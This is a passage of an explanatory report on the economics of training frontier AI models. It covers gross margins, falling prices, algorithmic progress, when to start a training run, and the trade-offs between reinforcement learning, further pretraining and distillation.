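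When a better model attracts customers, nearly all the extra revenue is gross profit if the company has leased chips standing idle, but much less of it is if the chips are already busy. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% and its compute costs by 64%. In the third, revenue rose by 47% and compute costs by 77%, partly because the company had to buy expensive compute at short notice.

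### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both argued that a company can lose money every year even though each of its models makes a profit. In Amodei's illustration, a company spends $100 million training a model in the first year. In the second year, it earns $200 million from that model and spends $1 billion training the next one. In the third year, it earns $2 billion from the second model and spends $10 billion on a third. The first two models each earn twice what they cost, but the company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third.

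The arithmetic is right, and it is the correct way to judge whether a past run paid for itself, but it leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a 50% gross margin, $200 million of revenue leaves the model $100 million of gross profit, just enough to cover its training. The pattern is also risky, because the first two models together earn $1.1 billion more than they cost, while a third that failed to sell would lose $10 billion.

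A bigger assumption is that revenue grows tenfold each time training costs do. In Hao and Merrill's most favorable case, ten times the compute only slightly more than doubles gross profit, so most of the growth would have to come from new markets, better methods and later training. This seems to be roughly what happened at Anthropic, where revenue grew twelvefold in a year, probably faster than the compute of its typical final run.

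In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the argument on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they estimated the financial results of everything the company sold from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5 and its update.

| GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference | $4 billion |
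| Gross profit | $2 billion (a margin of about 30%) |
| Staff, marketing and administration, without research | $1.7 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

Gross profit covered less than half of the research spending, so by this measure GPT-5 did not pay for itself. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that counting four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. Some of that spending went into later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 happened earlier.

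Their test covers a whole research programme, but the final run can be judged separately. If it took about 10% of the $5 billion, in line with OpenAI's share for final runs in 2024, it cost about $0.5 billion. It would then have paid for itself if at least a quarter of the $2 billion gross profit was money OpenAI would not have made by selling only its older models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was, because outsiders don't know how much customers would have spent on those models.

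The cost of serving free users also lowers the margin. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that serving paying users cost $4.5 billion in 2025, roughly half of all inference spending. On $13.1 billion of revenue, the margin before the cost of free users would have been about 66%. A company that offers its larger model only to subscribers could therefore break even on much less revenue than one that offers it to everybody.

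### How quickly prices fall and models age

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only four months, and Sevilla and colleagues say Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out quickly, because the owner has to earn back a model's cost before a rival or successor makes it obsolete.

Prices for a given level of performance fall quickly too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, answering a question from a hard science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that prices fall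 fastest for new abilities, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium only briefly.

Such a decline would make the break-even condition much harder to meet. Suppose the number of tokens sold and the 50% margin stay constant, but the price of the extra capability falls by 47% each quarter. Over nine months, the company would earn 1.8 times its first-quarter revenue, compared with three times at steady prices. To collect the same $2.52 billion, it would need $464 million a month of extra revenue in the first quarter, or $577 million a month if the price fell by 66% each quarter.

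Other estimates of the decline are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices across the market and found that they fell by about half each year after adjusting for quality, while the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10%. Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, but the gap indicates that most of the decline occurs when someone releases a cheaper model of similar quality, rather than when a company cuts the price of an existing model. Buyers' cost per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens.

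A company at the frontier can avoid much of the fall as long as it keeps improving its models. Anthropic estimated that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. This is far less than 47% because customers moved to newer and better models. The revenue from a larger run is therefore safer the longer rivals take to match the model.

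A base model may also outlast the product that first used it. If GPT-4o and o3 share much the same base, as they seem to, OpenAI could spread the cost of that pretraining over nearly a year of sales or more, even though it replaced its products faster. A company should subtract the cost of further training for each new product from the extra profit.

The table gives the extra monthly revenue that the $1.26 billion step needs at steady prices, for different margins and selling lives.

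| Gross margin | 4 months | 9 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,050 million | $467 million | $233 million |
| 50% | $630 million | $280 million | $140 million |
| 80% | $394 million | $175 million | $88 million |

The requirement is twelve times as high in the worst case as in the best, but the choice between the two values of γ makes a difference of only 13%.

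## Is it better to train now or to wait?

A company that waits a year could probably match the loss of a $1.4 billion run for about $330 million, if chips and training methods keep improving at recent rates. Training now is better only if having the model a year earlier earns more than the $1.1 billion that waiting would save. A frontier company can count on less of this saving than a follower, because it has to find the better methods itself, partly by training large models.

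### Why the same loss gets cheaper each year

A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year because chips improve. Training methods also improve, so reaching the same loss takes less compute. Effective compute is the amount the old method would have needed for the same result, which equals the actual compute times a compute multiplier. If the multiplier is three after a year, a dollar buys about 4.2 times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

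Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, using about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. The multiplier varied with the test text, from 45 on research papers and 48 on private code to 127 on mathematics. If DeepSeek overtrained its model, as developers with many users tend to do, part of the multiplier comes from that choice rather than from a worse method.

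The usual historical estimate for the whole field comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The study put the total gain at 22,000×, which doesn't quite fit, since that is only 2.5× a year over eleven years. According to a later critique, the study partly confused better methods with bigger runs, and correcting for this might cut the total about tenfold.

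*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures how much capability rises with compute within one family of models, then attributes the rest of the progress to better methods. Based on two of Meta's Llama families, it estimates the gains from better methods at 4× and 5× a year, but the 95% intervals reach from 1× or 2× up to 10×.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that agree closely: the eight-month halving, Dario Amodei's figure of about 4× a year, and about 3× from *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei was guessing and *The Price of Progress* starts from the price of running models, which can fall without training getting any cheaper. Epoch AI also uses 3×, with a range of 2× to 6×, but its *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change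 some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the historical gain by removing well-known improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer replaced from 2017 onwards. It was only 7.9 times as efficient, so a company can't assume that the gains from its latest ideas will multiply either.

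The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the study takes as the 2023 level, the efficiency gain from switching to Transformers was 352×. Moving from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. In very small runs, the total stayed below 100×, even with allowances for better data and tokenizers. The 352× figure is a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

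Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found modest gains at small scale. They combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, for a combined 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. Patel and Han think the main achievement of the newer recipes was to stop very large runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure. They also suspect that carefully selecting text matters less for large models.

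A company deciding whether to wait needs to know how much more efficient next year's method will be than this year's at the scale of the planned run. A historical average can be a poor guide to this. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. A company that already uses mixture-of-experts models would not get that 63% gain by waiting.

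Davidson guesses that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, which would keep most of this inflation out of their figures. But gains can still be uneven. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so the benefit of waiting a year could have varied greatly depending on when the wait began.

### How long should a run last?

The same growth limits how long a run is worth continuing. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed release date T, who has to choose the start date S. An early start gives the run more time. A late start gives it better chips and methods, which the developer then keeps until the end. If the effective compute that the budget delivers per unit of time grows at a rate g, the total by the release date is:

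F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the effective compute per unit of time at the outset. F is highest where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

T − S = 1/g

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 3× growth a year, g is 1.10 and the best run lasts 0.91 years, or about 11 months. At 10× growth a year, g is 2.30 and the best run lasts about 5 months.

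A training run a few months longer or shorter than the best length loses little effective compute. The table gives the effective compute for runs of different lengths, calculated with the formula, as a share of the most the developer could have achieved by the release date.

| Length of run | Growth of 3× a year | Growth of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 88% |
| 6 months | 86% | 99% |
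| 12 months | almost 100% | 63% |
| 18 months | 86% | 30% |

The paper's own results depend on what the developer expects to improve while it waits:

| What improves | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The estimate of how fast training methods improve came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match one well-known result fell 44-fold in seven years. Sevilla and colleagues thought this rate was probably too slow for some kinds of progress. They also considered a developer that can add new chips during a run. Such a developer has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, because it can spend the money when it arrives, but its training recipe is more or less fixed from the start. In that case, the best length for a training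 run is 10.2 months.

Epoch AI later estimated that the longest sensible training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, assuming yearly growth of 3× from better methods and 1.35× from better chips. Training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020 and, at that rate, would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take two years. After that, developers could keep up the growth in compute only by adding chips faster.

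The largest training runs last three to four months, according to gw. At growth of 3× a year, a run of that length would give up 31% to 43% of the compute the developer could have had by the same date. One explanation is that developers don't work to a fixed date. In a reply to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a defender of the formula accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The defender still expects a limit of about a year to hold. The formula also fits badly when a developer rents a small part of a large cloud. Such a developer can wait until shortly before the deadline and use many more chips at once, since 100,000 chips for one month cost about the same as 25,000 for four.

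### What a year's delay saves

Suppose a company could start a $1.4 billion run today, and that methods improve by 3× a year and chips by 1.4×. The cost of reaching the same loss falls to:

$1.4 billion / (3 × 1.4) = $333 million

Most of the saving comes early, because each further month takes a percentage off a smaller bill.

| Wait | Cost of the same loss | Saving | Saving per month of waiting |
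|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $978 million | $422 million | $141 million |
| 6 months | $683 million | $717 million | $119 million |
| 12 months | $333 million | $1,067 million | $89 million |
| 24 months | $79 million | $1,321 million | $55 million |

Waiting a year would cut the run's cost by more than half across a wide range of growth rates. If methods improved by 2× and chips by 1.25×, the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, the run would cost $560 million a year later. At the high end, 6× and 1.47×, it would cost $159 million. Even if methods improved by 3× while chip rents rose by 40%, as they did in the six months to April 2026, the cost would fall to about $650 million.

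Against this the company has to set the gross profit it would lose by not having the model. If the model brings in an extra profit of p a month until some date T, and the company starts after waiting t months, then:

Profit = p × (T − t) − C × e^(−gt)

C is today's cost of the run. Profit is highest if the company starts the run when its cost has fallen to p/g. With the growth assumed here, 1/g is 8.4 months, so the company should start as soon as the run costs no more than 8.4 months of the extra gross profit it will bring.

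For a $1.4 billion run, that means at least $167 million a month. At a 50% margin, the company would need $335 million of extra revenue a month, about 6% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A run can therefore be profitable today and still be worth postponing. For example, a model might earn $100 million a month for the next 18 months. Training it now would cost $1.4 billion and bring in $1.8 billion, a profit of $400 million. If the company waits 4.3 months, the run would cost $836 million and the remaining 13.7 months of sales would bring in $1.37 billion, a profit of about $530 million.

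The company could also wait and then spend the whole $1.4 billion. It would have 4.2 times the effective compute, which would remove a further 20% to 23% of the reducible loss under the two Chinchilla exponents.

### Rivals, idle chips and lessons

Competition is the hardest factor to include in the calculation. If rivals train now and the company waits, it may lose customers before the cheaper model arrives, and $100 million a month would then underestimate the cost of the delay. But an early start can also lose its advantage. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* recall that the Human Genome Project had to switch to a newer sequencing method because a later rival was using it, and the two finished their first drafts at about the same time. One commenter points out that an AI developer can avoid this problem by saving a half-trained model and resuming with better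 methods, as long as the new methods can use the old parameters.

If the company has already paid for its chips, training now can be cheaper than waiting. If it could recover only half of the $1.4 billion by using its cluster for something else, training now would cost $700 million, and a year's wait would save $367 million instead of $1.07 billion. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, training now would cost almost nothing and waiting would cost $333 million. In 2026, with H100s sold out for months, most owners probably had other uses for them.

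The calculation also assumes that better methods arrive by themselves. That is roughly true for a follower, which can read papers, hire people and copy what works, but a leader has to pay for the research. Kaplan, replying to OpenAI, warns that companies under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train (summarised by Lorica, 2026, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A company that waits by choice can do the same. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that a developer without large runs may miss methods that help only at large scale. Anthropic has put off a pretraining run until January 2027 but is still running many other large experiments.

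The risk that a training run fails is a reason both to wait and to train now. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, when training its OPT models, couldn't keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two without manual intervention. If one run in five failed completely, waiting would save about $270 million more, because the failed runs would be cheaper too. But a company whose run fails this year knows what went wrong and has time to try again before all its rivals have caught up.

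### If research itself is speeding up

The figure of three a year may already be out of date. A small team spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup.

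The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) finds that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

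METR measured capability, not the compute needed to reach a given loss, so its figure doesn't convert directly into a compute multiplier. But suppose METR's factor applied to methods alone. Doubling their pace would raise the yearly gain from 3× to 9×, while chips would still improve by 1.4×.

| Pace of methods | Gain from methods in a year | $1.4 billion run, a year later | 1/g | Extra gross profit a month that justifies starting now |
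|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3× | $333 million | 8.4 months | $167 million |
| 1.3 times | 4.2× | $240 million | 6.8 months | $206 million |
| 2 times | 9× | $111 million | 4.7 months | $296 million |
| 3 times | 27× | $37 million | 3.3 months | $424 million |

Doubling the pace adds only about $220 million to the saving from a full year's wait, because a year's wait at the original pace already saves most of the cost. It makes a bigger difference to short delays, raising the saving from a three-month wait from $422 million to $657 million. The best length for a training run also drops to under five months, closer to the three or four months that outsiders estimate.

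Faster progress also shortens the time in which a finished model can sell. A rival with the same methods could reach the model's loss for a tenth of its original cost after 19 months at the old pace, or after 11 months at double that pace. The shorter selling life is equally bad for a run started today and one started next year. But a lead of a few months is worth more when each month brings a bigger improvement, which favours starting now. The table leaves out this effect because it holds the value of a month's lead constant.

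METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. In response to that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moves the expected date for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. This means AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers working without AI. If the forecast is right, waiting a year could bring far more than a 9× gain. But a leader that doesn't train its best model can't use that model in its research, so it may never get the cheap run it was waiting for.

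Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they need more compute to test their ideas, and once he counts the growth in that compute, AI's share drops below half. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45, so doubling R&D compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. Anthropic spent more than $4.5 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. Doubling that would have cost at least as much again, over four times what a year's delay saves on one $1.4 billion run. The extra spending would pay off only if the company spread it over many models or sold much more of each.

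## How has the price of the next run changed what companies build?

In 2025 AI companies put their extra training compute mainly into reinforcement learning (RL) on fairly small base models, because it improved their products more per dollar than a larger pretraining run. They released larger models again in 2026, at prices much closer than before to those of their cheaper models. One large run now costs a small share of what a leading company earns, so the need for more chips, time, data or safety work can delay it as easily as the need for more money.

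### GPT-4.5, a good forecast and a poor product

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. The model took about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, more than OpenAI had in any single cluster. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the engineers had to train it across several clusters. Willison (2025) reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Those prices were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's.

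Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 did worse on several benchmarks than newer reasoning models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company.

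Less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to it on 14 July. According to Techzine, a spokesperson said that the new GPT-4.1 was similar or better in important areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to prioritise future models. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* lists GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8 per million tokens. Some customers objected, including one on OpenAI's developer forum who called GPT-4.5 far better and offered to pay more for it. Chips serving GPT-4.5 could not be used for cheaper models or research, and another user in the same thread summed up the explanation from OpenAI's Kevin Weil as needing the GPUs back.

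GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded the trend that tmychow estimated in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute and how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as scaling laws predict, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a sign that further scaling may not always bring proportional economic value.

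By a rough calculation, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $2 per H100-hour, the run cost about $280 million. To recover that at a 50% gross margin over the four and a half months the model was on sale to developers, OpenAI needed about $124 million a month in revenue it would not otherwise have earned, equal to the fees of 620,000 extra subscribers at $200 a month. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how close it came. The calculation leaves out any value the model may have had as research.

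### Why GPT-5 took less compute

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer estimates that continuing this trend with GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, costing $1.4 billion at $2 per GPU-hour. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI considers this very likely but is uncertain of the exact numbers, and its estimate covers only the final training run.

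In Epoch AI's explanation, most language models until about September 2024 took around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, developers could then triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as from tripling pretraining compute. They could also cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match the performance of $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is rough, because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. The $200 million may also be too low, because GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, according to a footnote to that number.

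OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and compute for experiments. Post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute with a large model because the model has to work through its practice tasks. Post-training also needs good tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

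Other companies did the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The change didn't make development cheaper. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run used less compute.

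### The curve for reinforcement learning

In pretraining, more compute always lowers the loss a little further, at least according to the fitted law. RL on a given model instead approaches a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that a model gets right on problems held out from training, and fitted this curve:

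R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on RL, and C_mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. Most of the RL recipes in the paper's later comparisons had a B of around 2. The invented example below uses that value, with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours.

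| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.4% | – |
| 1,000 | 28.0% | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 12.0 |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 12.0 |
| 8,000 | 57.6% | 5.6 |
| 16,000 | 59.4% | 1.8 |
| 32,000 | 59.8% | 0.4 |

A company that stopped at 1,000 hours would think returns were rising, and one that continued to 32,000 would waste most of its money.

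Far above the midpoint, the curve turns into a power law:

R ≈ A − D / C^B, with D = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B

The RL curve has the same form as the pretraining law turned upside down, with a ceiling instead of a floor. With an exponent B of 2, ten times the compute removes about 99% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, whereas in pretraining it removes about a third of the reducible loss. The two exponents describe different things, because the RL curve follows one model through one run on fixed problems, while the Chinchilla law compares separate runs in which both the model and the amount of training text grow.

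The curves also differ at low compute, where a power law has no lower bound, which makes power laws poor at forecasting RL. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The true ceiling was about 65% of problems, and the saturating curve predicted 64.5%. When they dropped the data before 5,000 hours, the power law's prediction fell to 74%, while the saturating curve's prediction stayed the same.

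A forecast like this costs much more, relative to the final run, than a pretraining forecast. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of the run to predict the second, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs at least 10,000 times smaller. At the B200's index price of $3.68 an hour, half of Khatri and colleagues' largest run would cost about $184,000. For a $100 million RL run, the first half would cost about $50 million.

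The ceiling depends partly on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the chips that generated the attempts and the chips that updated the model had been calculating slightly different probabilities. Letting the model generate up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. Some recipes that did better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a company that chooses its recipe from short runs may choose the wrong one.

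RL's effect on other tasks is also harder to predict than its effect on the task used for training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The researchers also found that forecasts of later training were more reliable for some problem mixes and test subjects than for others. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made good forecasts for runs up to 100 times larger in two computer games, after replacing the raw game score with a rating like those used for chess players. But in one game the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and they argue that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment. A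 company that wants to sell accounting agents therefore can't assume that a scaling curve measured on mathematics will apply.

### Does RL make a better base model worth more?

In Khatri's experiments, the larger base model surpassed the smaller one's result with a sixth of the RL compute, and its performance was on course to level off much higher. A larger pretraining run can therefore save money later and make further RL worthwhile.

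Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the connection directly. They trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games, then used RL to teach a selection of them to solve chess puzzles. Their law combines the two stages:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of it. The first term gives R at C_ref, and it was higher for models with a lower loss. The second term gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grew with the amount of pretraining text. The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs stopped well before the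 curve flattened, and in that range a saturating curve is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

In these experiments, a better base and more RL reinforced each other. The same pattern appeared in a model with a billion parameters trained on mathematical text, but that test used 14 checkpoints from one pretraining run rather than independent models. Chess puzzles are also very different from office work.

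The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% of all FLOP, and the fitted law gave 28% for one with 680 million. Shen and colleagues counted operations, but a company pays for chip time. If utilisation is 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL, a 28% share of the operations makes up 61% of the bill. A company minimising cost should therefore do somewhat less RL than their law implies, or run it more efficiently. In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated attempts for the other 16 to train on.

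Gains from RL would also stay cheap for only a limited time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase the RL compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months. At that point, tripling RL compute would double the whole training budget, and tripling it again would nearly triple the budget. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs and to use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5.

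### Three other uses for the money

A company can improve its model's answers without a new training run by letting the model write more before it answers, or by having it make several attempts and keeping the best. This adds to the cost of every answer. For a model with a trillion parameters, 5,000 extra tokens take about 10¹⁶ operations, or 6 cents on an H100 at $2 an hour and 10% utilisation. The extra $1.26 billion needed to go from a 10²⁶ to a 10²⁷ FLOP run would pay for those tokens in about 23 billion answers. Longer answers cost less for a small number of hard questions, but a larger run may be cheaper if nearly every question needs the extra quality.

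Repeated attempts are useful mainly where software can recognise a correct answer, and RL can reduce their value. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the base model almost always failed, RL raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%.

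Vladimir Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic already give old models more pretraining between major releases. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives an idea of how much the extra training helps. Suppose a company has the best model that can be trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens.

| Next step | Cost | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the old model to twice the text | $139 million | 0.0069 |
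| Train a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $278 million | 0.0073 |
| Continue the old model to ten times the text | $1.25 billion | 0.017 |
| Train a new model with 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.39 billion | 0.021 |

Training the old model further, until it has seen twice the text, gives nearly all the gain of the new model at half the price, and serving it costs the same as before. Going to ten times the text saves only a tenth of the cost, loses almost a fifth of the gain, and would need 160 trillion tokens of good text. The first row is a little optimistic, because a developer normally lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run and has to raise it again to continue, which at first makes the model worse.

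**Distillation** trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that followed in the text. The student is usually better than the same small model trained on text alone, though not as good as the teacher.

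Suppose the teacher has 3.3 trillion parameters, the best size for 10²⁷ FLOP under the refit, and the student has 1 trillion. Running the teacher over the student's 16 trillion training tokens costs about $150 million, and training the student costs another $139 million. If users then need 500 trillion tokens, serving them with the student instead of the teacher saves about $3.2 billion at 40% utilisation, more than twice the cost of training the teacher. A company can therefore justify a very large model that few customers use directly. This also makes a model's cost harder to define, and Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for the larger model that wrote its training text.

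Rivals can distil too, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. This shortens how long a large run earns a premium. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer.

### Larger models again

Anthropic released its largest models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026 but hasn't published their sizes. Nesov's guess for the first Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only about 1.5 times GPT-4.5's probable compute, so the move back to larger models may have raised training compute only modestly. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, though, is more than three times as high as Nesov's for Fable 5. OpenAI reached a loss far below GPT-4.5's in 2026, but better methods can also lower loss, so this doesn't show whether Epoch AI was right to predict that GPT-6 would use more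 compute than GPT-4.5.

The change in prices is clearer. The last column gives the cost of a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A reasoning model's output includes the tokens it generates while working through the problem, so real requests often cost more than this figure.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
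| GPT-4.5 (2025) | $75 | $150 | 90 cents |
| o1 (price in 2025) | $15 | $60 | 21 cents |
| GPT-4o (price in 2025) | $2.50 | $10 | 3.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | $2 | $8 | 2.8 cents |
| Fable 5.1 (2026) | $10 | $50 | 15 cents |
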